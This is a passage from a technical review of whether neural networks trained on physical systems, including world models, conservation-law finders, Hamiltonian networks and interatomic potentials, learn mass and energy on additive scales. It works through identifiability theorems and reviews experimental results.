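- No two latents affect exactly the same set of observations.
- For each observation, take its rates of change with respect to the latents that affect it. No fixed weighted sum of these rates is zero everywhere, unless all the weights are zero.

The second condition can fail when an observation shows a total. Suppose one display shows z₁ and another shows z₁ + z₂. The second display responds equally to both latents, so the difference between its two rates of change is always zero. The displays have three dependencies on the true latents, and also three on the latents' rescaled sum and difference, because the second display depends only on the sum. The method could therefore return the sum and difference instead of z₁ and z₂.

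*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates blocks of latents instead of individual ones. Besides the usual pairs, it trains on pairs of observations that share some latents while the others vary, such as the same crate filmed under different lighting. One block of codes is required to agree within each of these pairs. Once the codes are a rotation of the latents, any disagreement means that the block contains some of the varying latents. If the pairs cover every direction in which those latents can vary, agreement means that the block contains none of them, and because Q is a rotation, the remaining codes contain none of the shared latents. If the lighting and the camera angle always changed together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would never change, and the method could treat it as a shared latent.

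In a simulation, Hua and colleagues used the same trained encoder throughout and changed only the pairs. The leak into the shared block was 0.33 without the pairs, 0.003 with them, and 1.06 with the pairs shuffled. So the improvement came from the information in the pairs.

If mass is the only latent in its block, this method recovers it up to sign, and the method in *DSReg* does the same under its own conditions. But both methods only rotate the codes, so they cannot undo a nonlinear change of scale. If the Gaussian latent is log mass, they recover log mass rather than mass itself.

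### Applying the theorem to mass

Klindt and colleagues make no claim about mass, but their theorem can be applied to it. Mass cannot be exactly Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable is sometimes negative, but it can be approximately Gaussian if the masses cluster well above zero. If they have a mean of 10 kg and a standard deviation of 2 kg, the code for a mass of m kg would be (m − 10)/2, or its negative. Standardising discards both the zero and the unit, so the code is at best an interval scale. As with the code 2m + 5, values of the code add only after we subtract the code for zero mass, which is −5 for (m − 10)/2.

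If masses range from pebbles to boulders, log mass is more plausibly Gaussian than mass itself. Suppose log mass is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical mass is 2 kg, so that the code is ln(m/2). Adding logarithmic codes multiplies the masses, apart from a constant factor. For example, the codes of 4 kg and 8 kg bodies sum to the code of a 16 kg body.

Someone who sees only the codes does not know the typical mass or the standard deviation. A wrong guess about the typical mass multiplies every mass by a constant, and a wrong guess about the standard deviation raises every mass to a power. Apart from a possible reversal of order, the codes therefore determine mass on a log-interval scale, as the order of momentum does.

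Merging two equal bodies once can determine the unknown power, because doubling the mass always raises log mass by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the code rises by 0.5, the standard deviation of log mass must be (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.39, so e^(1.39 × code) is proportional to mass. Merging two equal bodies of a different mass tests this. The code should again rise by 0.5, whereas a code linear in mass would rise by more for heavier bodies.

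We can't tell which case we are in from the distribution of the codes, because training makes them Gaussian whatever the world is like. Any continuous quantity has some increasing recoding that makes it Gaussian, and if the recoded quantity also follows the dynamics in the theorem, training recovers that recoding. The scale therefore depends on which masses occur in the training data and how they change, and the objective doesn't involve combining bodies. A network trained on parcels and one trained on quarry data could both satisfy the theorem and still store mass on different scales.

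The theorem is even less useful for rigid bodies. A mass that never changes has ρ = 1, so the linear, quadratic and cubic parts of the code all have a correlation of 1, and curved codes incur no penalty. Evidence about the scale would have to come from how mass affects other variables, as in collisions.

### Energy from two temperatures

For energy, there is a route by which prediction does lead to addition. Suppose a system exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature until it reaches equilibrium. Statistical physics gives the probability of each state s as

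p(s) = exp(−βE(s))/Z,

where E(s) is the energy of the state, β is the inverse of the temperature in suitable units, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A similar formula appears in Klindt and colleagues for the long-run density of a variable that drifts under constant noise. If the drift pushes the variable downhill in energy, the square of the noise level plays the part of temperature.

Now compare the same system at two temperatures. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

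ln(p_hot(s)/p_cold(s)) = (β_cold − β_hot)E(s) + ln(Z_cold/Z_hot).

The last term is the same for every state, so the log ratio is energy times one constant, plus another. The table shows this for a three-state system with β = 1 when hot and β = 2 when cold.

| Energy of the state | Probability when hot | Probability when cold | Log ratio | Log ratio minus that of the lowest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
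| 0 | 70.5% | 87.9% | −0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 11.9% | 0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.78 | 3 |

A model that predicts how often each state occurs at each temperature is enough to compute the log ratio of a state's probabilities at two temperatures, without energy labels. A classifier that predicts from a state whether the system was hot or cold can also provide this ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of hot and cold examples, its ideal log odds equal the log ratio.

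The ratio also avoids the problem of the three codes for mass. If a model describes a continuous state by m² instead of m, its probability densities change by a factor that depends on the state, but this factor is the same at both temperatures and cancels in the ratio. A single temperature is not enough, because the logarithm of one density combines the energy with the effect of the recoding.

If two parts of a system are independent at both temperatures, the probability of a joint state is the product of the separate probabilities, so the log ratios add. For two copies of the system in the table, one with energy 1 and the other with energy 3, the log ratio is 0.78 + 2.78 = 3.56. When both are in their lowest states, it is −0.44, so the difference is 4, the sum of the two energies. Subtracting the log ratio of a reference state sets the zero of the energy scale, and the difference in β sets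 its unit.

This derivation depends on equilibrium and on independent parts. If the parts interact, as two bodies joined by a spring do, the log ratio still tracks the energy of the whole but is no longer a sum over parts. To test for equilibrium, we can compare a third temperature with the first and plot the new log ratios against the old ones. If the system is in equilibrium, the points fall on a straight line. The method also needs accurate probabilities for rare states. If a model doubles the true probability that the cold system has energy 3, its estimate of that energy falls from 3 to 2.31.

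### When a fixed-size summary must be a sum

The straight line between log ratios has a counterpart in statistics called a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the observations reveal about an unknown quantity. Suppose a model observes many identical, independent parts at an unknown temperature and has to predict what further parts will do. Multiplying the probabilities of n parts gives exp(−β × total energy)/Zⁿ, so the total energy and the number of parts are sufficient for the temperature, and the model doesn't need to store the state of every part.

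The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which its three namesakes published separately in 1935 and 1936, runs in the other direction. Suppose that a summary of fixed size is sufficient however many observations there are. Under the conditions below, the probabilities must have the exponential form

p(x) = c(x) exp(η₁T₁(x) + … + η_kT_k(x) − A),

in which only the η's and A depend on the unknown parameter. The sums of T₁, …, T_k over the observations are then a sufficient summary.

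The case of a single number shows where addition comes from. Let u(x) be the log ratio of an observation's probabilities at temperatures 1 and 2, and v(x) the log ratio at temperatures 1 and 3. Because the observations are independent, both log ratios add. Suppose the total of u is a sufficient summary. It must then determine the total of v, so for some function F,

v(x) + v(y) = F(u(x) + u(y)).

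Setting y = x shows that v is a function of u, which turns the equation into a version of Cauchy's functional equation. If the functions are continuous and u takes every value in some interval, then v = au + b for some constants a and b. All the log ratios are therefore linear functions of a single quantity T, which is energy for a system in equilibrium.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The observations are independent and follow the same distribution once the parameter is fixed.
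- The possible values do not depend on the parameter. Suppose stones have passed through a sieve with holes of unknown size, and every size up to that of the holes is equally likely. The largest stone then contains all the information about the holes, and the summary is a maximum, as with rods laid side by side.
- The densities are smooth and the summary is continuous. Otherwise, a single number could store a whole list of observations by interleaving their digits.

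A network with a fixed amount of memory that predicted perfectly for any number of parts would therefore need to store a summary equivalent to these sums. The theorem determines each part's contribution to the sums, up to a choice of unit and an additive constant. It does not guarantee that the stored variable is itself additive, because the network could store, for example, the square of the total energy.

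The quantity that adds also depends on the probability distribution, and it may not be the physical amount. If the masses of stones follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, the sufficient summary is their total mass. But if log mass is Gaussian with an unknown mean and a known spread, the sufficient summary is the sum of the log masses, which is the log of the product of the masses. For a system in thermal equilibrium, the laws of physics make total energy the sufficient summary.

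## Networks that look for conserved quantities or are built to sum over parts

A network trained only to predict can store energy on almost any scale, so some researchers build assumptions from physics into the training or the architecture. Some train a network to output a number that stays constant along a trajectory, others derive the motion from a learned energy function, and others compute a total by adding contributions from parts. These designs differ greatly in how much they restrict the scale.

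### Training a network to output a constant

Suppose we have recordings of many swings of a frictionless pendulum, each with a different start. A state consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and a trajectory is the series of states in one swing. The network takes a single state s and outputs a number I(s). Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, train such a network to minimise the average of

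(I(next state) − I(current state))².

A network that outputs 7 for every state has no error, so the loss must be designed to rule out trivial constants. Bukowski and colleagues add a penalty when the variance of the output across trajectories falls below a threshold. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, instead divides the variance within trajectories by the variance between them.

Neither loss fixes a scale, because each requires a constant total but puts no condition on sums over parts. If three swings have energies of 1, 2 and 3 joules, a network that outputs the energy E gives 1, 2 and 3, and one that outputs E³ gives 1, 8 and 27. Both outputs are constant along each swing and differ between swings. The same holds for any one-to-one function of E. The loss does not guarantee order either. The function (E − 2)² gives 1, 0 and 1, which is also constant along each swing and varies enough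 between swings to satisfy the guard.

Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *AI Poincaré*, counted conserved quantities by measuring how many dimensions a trajectory fills. A pendulum has two state variables, but its trajectory is a one-dimensional curve, so it has one conserved quantity. The method gave the right count for all five systems they tried. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so to find a formula they had to choose one, which they did by assigning the values 1 and 2 to two chosen trajectories. These two values don't rule out a nonlinear function of the energy. If the two energies are 1 and 2, the function (E² + 2)/3 also gives 1 and 2, but it gives 3.67 for an energy of 3. Only the search for a simple formula can favor E over this function.

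A guard can also favour a particular scale, possibly the wrong one. *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2021) adds random noise to the states and pushes the spread of the resulting outputs towards a fixed value in every group of states. If the noise is small, this favours an output that is equally steep on every trajectory. For a mass on a spring, the trajectories are circles in position and velocity, given suitable units. Energy is half the squared radius, so it gets steeper as the circle grows, while the radius is equally steep everywhere. The guard would therefore favour the radius, which is proportional to the square root of energy, over energy itself.

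Ha and Jeong judge the output by its correlation with the true quantity, which would hardly reveal such an error. For example, if the radii are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the correlation between the radius and its square is 0.996.

### What the constancy loss recovers in practice

Bukowski and colleagues tested their network on simulated projectiles, pendulums and masses on springs. In one version they added a weak penalty that pulled the output at the start of each trajectory towards the true energy, up to a choice of unit and zero point. The table gives R², the squared correlation between output and energy.

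| Training | Projectile | Pendulum | Mass on a spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy and energy labels | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Constancy alone | 0.711 | 0.00056 | 0.0002 |

The near-zero values are worse than a curved scale alone would produce. A function such as (E − 2)² could explain them, since it has no correlation with E when energies are spread evenly around 2. The network may also have found a quantity that is not conserved but changes little between simulated steps, which are only 0.005 seconds apart. For the mass on the spring, the average squared change in position over one step is about 1/4,000 of the position's variance. For the projectile, horizontal velocity is also conserved, so the output could mix it with energy. Bukowski and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could change with another random start.

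They also trained a network with the form T(v) + V(q), where T depends only on velocity and V only on position. Trained on energy labels, it reached an R² of at least 0.9999 on all three systems. In principle, this form could fix the scale of energy without labels. For example, squaring the energy gives T² + 2TV + V², and the network can't represent the middle term because it depends on velocity and position together. By an argument like the one for Cauchy's equation, if f(T + V) is also a function of velocity plus a function of position, f can only multiply by a constant and add another. For the pendulum, whose only independent conserved quantity is energy, this would give an interval scale. For the projectile, any function of horizontal velocity could still be added to T, because horizontal velocity is also conserved.

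The same experiments included a diffusion model, which generates each next state by removing noise from a random guess. Its predictions were close to the true trajectories, but the energy along each predicted trajectory fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the simulated data. The ratios are this large because the energy in the simulated data varies only through rounding and other numerical errors. For the pendulum, the model's energy had a standard deviation of only 0.023, or about 0.2% of the range of starting energies. Still, a model can accurately predict a one-second trajectory without keeping energy constant.

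Ray's method turns the learned output into formulas. It trains ten networks from different random starts, keeps the one with the most constant output, and searches for formulas that match that output. It accepts a formula if its standard deviation along a trajectory averages less than 1% of its mean, and if it varies more than ten times as much between trajectories as within them. On nine simulated systems, Ray compared the method with four baselines: a network with a built-in energy function, a prediction network followed by a formula search, a regression method called SINDy, and an adversarial method called IRAS.

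Ray's method accepted a conservation law for each of the four systems that Ray counts as having one, and for none of the other five. For a mass on a spring, its best expression fluctuated by 0.01% of the expression's mean, compared with 0.23% for the best baseline. Only Ray's method succeeded on a predator-prey model whose conserved quantity contains logarithms.

These results give little evidence about scale. For the mass on a spring, the method found a combination of trigonometric functions instead of the usual quadratic energy. Some of the scoring is also doubtful. Ray counts the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, as having no conservation law, but without friction it conserves energy, so the method missed a law. For two masses held between walls by springs, one accepted expression was a logarithmic function of their total momentum. This cannot be an exact law, because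 the walls push on the masses through the outer springs and change their total momentum.

### Finding further quantities by deflation

A second network trained on the same loss may only learn a function of the conserved quantity the first one found. Neural deflation prevents this by changing the loss each time a conserved quantity is found. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works for any system whose direction of motion is known at each state.

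The gradient of I points in the direction in which I rises fastest. If I is conserved, this direction must be at right angles to the motion, so the loss is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The loss depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the output towards a constant does not reduce it, but it also gives no information about the scale of I. The gradient of f(I) is f′(I) times the gradient of I, so I and f(I) have the same loss wherever f′ is not zero.

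For a second network, the method scales the new gradient to length 1, takes its component perpendicular to the first network's gradient, and divides the loss by the squared length of that component. If the two gradients are 30 degrees apart, the component has length 0.5, so the division makes the loss four times as large. If the second network has learned a function of the first quantity, the component has length zero and the method treats the loss as infinite. The method compares each further network with all the earlier ones in the same way. Adriazola and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the loss is zero only if the new quantity is conserved and independent of the others. When adding a network makes the loss jump, the method leaves that network out of the count and stops.

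*Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2024) applied a related version to recorded trajectories. This version found all six conserved quantities of a six-particle Toda lattice, a chain with exponential forces between neighbours. The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain conserves energy and momentum, but the method found only one of them.

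Even when a network finds the correct number of conserved quantities, any invertible function of the whole list also works, so it could learn E + P³ and P instead of energy E and momentum P. Chemical reactions left less freedom because the quantities had to sum over molecules, which limited the alternatives to linear mixtures.

Some conserved quantities may also exist only in the region covered by the data. Near any state that is not at rest, a system with d state variables has d − 1 independent conserved quantities. For example, if x and y both grow at a rate equal to their own size, y/x stays constant. Adriazola and colleagues trained networks on squares centred on the point (2, 0). The loss stayed small for squares that stopped short of the origin, where y/x is undefined, but jumped near the origin once the square included it. For the double pendulum, the number of conserved quantities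 fell from three to two and then to one as the region grew, leaving only energy.

### Letting energy generate the motion

A Hamiltonian neural network uses its learned function to produce the motion. The function H depends on positions q and momenta p, and the state changes according to Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

In ordinary mechanical systems, H is the total energy. Chen and colleagues estimate the rates on the left from recorded trajectories and train the network until the derivatives of H match them.

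Replacing H with f(H) multiplies every rate of change by f′(H), by the chain rule. Since H is constant along a trajectory, so is this factor, and the system follows the same path at f′(H) times the speed. For a mass on a spring, with both the mass and the stiffness equal to 1, H is (q² + p²)/2 and one oscillation takes 6.28 seconds whatever the energy. With f(H) in place of H, it takes 6.28/f′(H) seconds.

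| Energy | Period from H | Period from H² | Period from ln H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.28 s | 6.28 s | 3.14 s |
| 1 | 6.28 s | 3.14 s | 6.28 s |
| 2 | 6.28 s | 1.57 s | 12.57 s |

f(H) matches the observed timing at every energy only if f′ = 1, so f(H) = H + c. Multiplying H by 2, for example, would double the speed. Mixing H with another conserved quantity would also change the motion, because two functions that generate the same motion have the same derivatives everywhere and can differ only by a constant.

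This design also makes energy add over separate systems, even though summing isn't built into the network. If two systems don't affect each other, the rates of change in each depend only on its own positions and momenta. The same must be true of the derivatives of H, so H must be a function of the first system's state plus a function of the second's. If H were the square of the total energy, each system would evolve faster when the other had more energy.

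All of this assumes that the network receives canonical coordinates, which are positions and momenta that satisfy Hamilton's equations in the form above. If it receives velocities instead of momenta, it can still fit the motion of a single body, but it learns energy divided by mass. For bodies of 1 kg and 3 kg joined by a spring of stiffness k, no function H fits, because the first body's motion requires ∂²H/∂q₁∂q₂ to be −k and the second's requires it to be −k/3.

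However, if the designer multiplies each velocity by an adjustable weight, no H fits unless the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. Searching for coordinates that allow a fit would then recover the mass ratio, as Mach's definition does from a collision.

Accurate timing also requires data that capture the forces. Chen and colleagues simulated six particles that repel each other strongly at very short range. The recorded steps were too coarse to show the brief collisions, so the particles seemed to move freely and then swap momenta. The Hamiltonian network learned an energy with almost no potential term. Deflation based on this network still yielded six conserved quantities, the correct number.

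### Learning the matrix as well

Canonical coordinates are often unknown, so Arora, Bihlo and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic machine learning of conservation laws from data*, use a more general equation, the skew-gradient form:

dx/dt = A(x)∇I(x).

Here x is the state in whatever variables are available, ∇I is the gradient of the conserved quantity, and A is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. A∇I is therefore perpendicular to ∇I, and I stays constant whatever the network learns. For one position and one momentum, Hamilton's equations are the special case in which A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

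Because the network also learns the matrix A, we can no longer infer the scale of I from timing. Replacing I with f(I) multiplies the gradient by f′(I), and dividing A by f′(I) cancels that factor, so the predicted motion is unchanged. For I², the new matrix is A/(2I), assuming I is never zero. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the matrix can offset a rescaling of the conserved quantity, and that any function of conserved quantities is also conserved.

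The networks found the right number of conserved quantities in four of five systems. In the fifth, a model of vortices, they found three of the four. For a mass on a spring, the learned quantity closely resembled the true energy when plotted. Since the equation permits any function f(I) of a conserved quantity I, that resemblance must come from the network and its training.

Requiring A to be constant would restore part of the scale. With one position and one momentum, f′(I) must then also be constant, so I is on an interval scale, possibly reversed. With two systems that do not interact, each could still have its own unit, because A could compensate for each separately. The learned total would then be a weighted sum of the energies, with weights that the motion does not determine.

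### Computing a total as a sum

Machine-learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions, so that chemists can simulate materials without solving the equations of quantum mechanics at every step. According to the review *Machine-learning interatomic potentials for materials science* (2021), most of them assume that atoms interact locally and write the total as

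E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N,

where Eᵢ depends on atom i and its surroundings. In MACE, a potential that Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, the neighbours of an atom are those within a cutoff distance. The network passes information between neighbours, usually in two rounds, so an atom's contribution can depend on atoms somewhat beyond the cutoff.

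If two groups of atoms are too far apart for this information to pass between them, each atom contributes the same energy as it would if the other group were absent. The predicted energy of both groups is then exactly the sum of their separate predictions. This holds even for a network with random weights, so the design guarantees additivity but not accuracy. The design also lets researchers train on small systems and apply the result to larger ones, with computing time that grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

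The scale comes from the labels, which are total energies from quantum calculations, but the sum restricts which labels the network can fit. Suppose a molecule has energy 3 and every system is labeled with its squared energy. One molecule gets the label 9, and two distant copies, with a total energy of 6, get 36. A network that outputs 9 for one molecule must output 18 for the pair, so it can't fit both labels.

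### Why the shares can be arbitrary

A correct total does not imply that each atom's share is physically meaningful. If the training data contain only water molecules, the network could raise every oxygen atom's share by 2 units and lower every hydrogen atom's share by 1 without changing any total, because each molecule has one oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms.

Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023) measure this freedom with a quantity they call local prediction rigidity in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*. They shift one atom's share slightly, let the rest of the model readjust, and calculate how steeply the error in the totals rises. A rigidity of zero means that other shares can compensate completely. In a toy model with two kinds of contribution that always occurred in the same ratio, both had very low rigidity. Adding one example made of only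 one kind raised the rigidity of both, because the shares of the second kind could then be found by subtraction.

The total determines each atom's share when all the atoms in a structure have identical surroundings. In a perfect diamond crystal, every carbon atom has the same arrangement of neighbours, so the network must give each one the total divided by the number of atoms. This argument doesn't apply at a surface or a defect, where the surroundings differ.

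Physics does not determine a unique division either. Kjeldal and Eriksen (2022), in *Decomposing Chemical Space*, compared several ways to divide the energy of small organic molecules among their atoms and found very different patterns. However, Uhlig, Tovey and Holm (2024), in *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials*, report that models trained only on total energies did well at reproducing atomic energies under one established definition. Noble gases may be a favourable case because their atoms interact weakly, leaving less energy to divide.

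Additive decoders apply the same idea to images by turning each object's latents into a separate image and summing the images pixel by pixel. If a decoder has learned to draw a ball in every position and a crate in every position, it can draw combinations of those positions that never occurred in training, provided neither object hides the other.

However, the decoder sums pixel values, and the latents can still have any scale because the decoder can undo any invertible recoding of each object's latents. Brightness can also move between the images, as energy can between atoms, because adding a constant to one image and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged.

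### Larger systems and long-range forces

Batatia and colleagues tested whether the energies predicted by potentials add over distant parts. They compared the predicted energy of two metal slabs 100 ångströms apart, far beyond any usual cutoff, with the sum of the predictions for each slab alone. UMA and a model from the ORB family, two other potentials trained on large datasets, failed the test. A potential can fail even if its last step is a sum over atoms. For example, if each atom's contribution depends on the composition of the whole system, adding a distant slab of another metal changes the contributions of the atoms in the first slab.

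Passing the test shows only that the prediction for a pair is consistent with the predictions for its parts. A large system may also contain arrangements of atoms that no small system has. *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly train potentials on small molecules and apply them to larger, related ones such as polymers, but that nobody had systematically measured how far this works.

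Electric forces cause a different problem, because the true energy of two separated groups of atoms may not equal the sum of their separate energies, even at distances where the network must predict that sum. Two ions that each carry one unit of charge have an interaction energy of about 1.4 electronvolts at 10 ångströms, and still 0.14 at 100 ångströms. A purely local potential predicts zero interaction energy if no information passes between the ions. Potentials with explicit electrostatics, the subject of *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), can include such interactions. The energy then depends on pairs of distant charges, and how to divide it between the two charges in a pair is again a matter of convention.

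### What the designer has to supply

Each design gets its scale, or fails to get one, from something that the designer provides before training.

| Design | What the designer supplies | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | Groups of states from the same trajectory | Any function of the conserved quantities that still varies |
| Hamiltonian network | Positions, canonical momenta and timing | An added constant |
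| Skew-gradient network | State variables and timing | At least any function of the conserved quantity with nonzero slope |
| Sum over parts | A list of parts and labelled totals | Shifts between parts that leave every total unchanged |

All the frames of an unbroken video clip belong to one trajectory, so video provides the groups, but a network must still extract the state from the pixels. Video also provides timing, but not momenta, which depend on masses that no single frame shows.

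Listing the parts is easy for atoms but harder for water poured from one tank into another. An incomplete list can also give misleading results. In the collision between the 1 kg and 3 kg bodies, 6 of the 8 joules were briefly in the spring between them. If the designer lists only the two bodies, the network has to make each body's share depend on the distance between them to match the total, and how it splits those 6 joules is arbitrary.

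## Testing trained world models for addition

A network trained on video has to infer mass from how objects move. Several research groups have tested which physical quantities can be read from trained networks. Their experiments give evidence about whether the information is present, but much less about whether the values add.

### Mass, drag and stiffness in PokeWorld

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes one object at a time. Each episode gives the object a new mass, drag and contact stiffness, but all objects look identical. Drag affects how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass affects how much a push changes its velocity. Stiffness hardly changes the motion and shows mainly in the height and length of the peak in contact force.

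The simulator records small grey images, the position and velocity of the finger, and the forces it senses. Tan and colleagues trained six versions of a world model on 4,000 episodes. Every version predicted its own future codes, and some also predicted the finger's motion, its touch readings or both. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted linear probes. The table gives each probe's R² on new episodes. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

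| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Log mass | Drag | Log stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
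| Comparison network trained with labels on all the inputs | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness became readable only when the network had to predict touch, and receiving touch as an input made no difference. According to Tan and colleagues, this is because encoding a parameter lowers the training loss only if the parameter changes the average of something the network predicts. Recordings of real robots gave a similar result. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network that received force as an input, with an R² of 0.91. After training, the R² was 0.88 if the network also had to predict force and −0.16 if it predicted only its own codes.

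The comparison network's score is not an upper limit for world models. The network recovered no stiffness when it received only the finger's commands and the object's path, extracted from the images. A world model that received images and predicted touch reached 0.43, perhaps because the images also show the finger.

Mass was hard to read from every version. A nonlinear encoding doesn't seem to be the reason, because a small neural probe, which could in principle learn a square root or an exponential, scored only 0.26 on the best version.

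A quantity that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model predicts. Tan and colleagues therefore measured how steeply a forecast changes with a parameter, and divided this by how steeply the true outcome changes with it. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the parameter as strongly as the true outcome does, and a ratio of 0 means the forecast does not depend on the parameter.

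For gliding objects, the version with all the inputs and targets had a ratio of 1.04 for drag, although a linear probe recovered drag from it much less well than the comparison network did. Conversely, another model, trained with extra targets related to the hidden parameters, allowed an almost perfect readout of drag during glides but predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

For mass, the test compared the models' predictions with and without a push. These models also received the object's position and velocity. The standard model had a probe score of 0.10 and a forecast ratio of 0.05. The extra targets raised the score to 0.48 but the ratio only to 0.23. Even a model given the true parameters reached a ratio of only 0.56.

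These results do not show whether the network recovers additive quantities or only their order. The ratio compares the slopes of two straight-line fits, so even a value of 1 would not show the shape of the dependence. The probes for mass and stiffness predict logarithms, so a perfect score for mass would have shown only that some combination of the network's units equals log mass, which is not additive. The extra training target for mass was also log mass, computed as the log of the contact force minus the log of the acceleration.

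### Good control with poor predictions

A model can be used to learn what happens to a pair of bodies only if its predictions are accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how closely three widely used world models meet their definition of faithfulness, which requires a model to give different states different codes and to correctly predict the codes of the states that follow. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from task rewards, while LeWM learns only by predicting its own codes. The three simple tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

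Their main measure is latent rollout consistency. They encode the start of an episode, let the model predict forward using only the recorded actions, and compare the code it predicts after a given number of steps with the code inferred from the real observations. The score is the R² between the two codes across 1,000 episodes, expressed as a percentage. The table gives the results for the pole and cart.

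| Model | 10 steps, true state as input | 30 steps, true state as input | Reward, true state as input | 10 steps, images as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 | 63.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 | 29.6 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 | 96.7 |

LeWM had the most accurate rollouts but the lowest reward. When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite their inaccurate rollouts. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between reward and rollout consistency was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predicted codes alone. The image-based models then lost much of their reward on the pendulum and the cart, so the removed parts must have been compensating for poor predictions.

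One weakness was in recovering velocity from images. On the cart, velocities decoded from the models' codes had 1 to 2% of the error of a shuffled control when the models received the true state, but 10 to 11% when they received images. This matters for mass because a body's mass is inferred from changes in its velocity. Supplying the true velocity raised TD-MPC2's score at 10 steps from 29.6 to 80.8 but lowered DreamerV3's.

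Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested inputs made by passing the true state through layers that scrambled it nonlinearly. LeWM solved the task with zero or one of these layers but failed with two or three. The scrambling lost no information, so an encoder could in principle have undone it.

Rollout consistency does not test for addition, because a model that stores m² can still be perfectly faithful. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed something similar with a planner that used the simulator's own dynamics in nonlinear coordinates. Linear probes recovered the state poorly even when predictions were perfect, and the planner's reward tracked prediction accuracy rather than the probe score.

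### Direction, gravity and number

Another problem is that large video models may not represent a physical variable in any one place. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to every layer of two kinds of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. On simulated videos of a rolling ball, the probes could recover the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but could recover the ball's direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

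To count the dimensions that encoded direction, they trained a probe, removed the dimension it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until nothing useful was left. This took 40 to 50 rounds. Changing the network's state along one of these dimensions left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the intended one, but changing it along all of them brought the error below half a degree. An experiment that uses a single unit or probe may therefore test only a small part of the code.

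The best layer is also uncertain. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found that information about whether a video is physically plausible was spread over the early and middle layers, while *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found it weakest in the early layers and most accessible in the middle to late ones. Joseph and colleagues did not test mass, force or energy, and the speeds of two balls do not add when the balls are joined.

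Gravity involves mass more directly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they did the same with a model given the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

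The transformer may have had too little information about the planet's mass. Force is proportional to that mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86, which is too inaccurate for computing distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With two, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the transformer predicted more accurately, even though the R² for force fell to about 0.9. Probes of this transformer recovered the shape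 of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The simulations kept the strength of the sun's pull fixed and did not depend on the planet's mass, so "force" here means acceleration.

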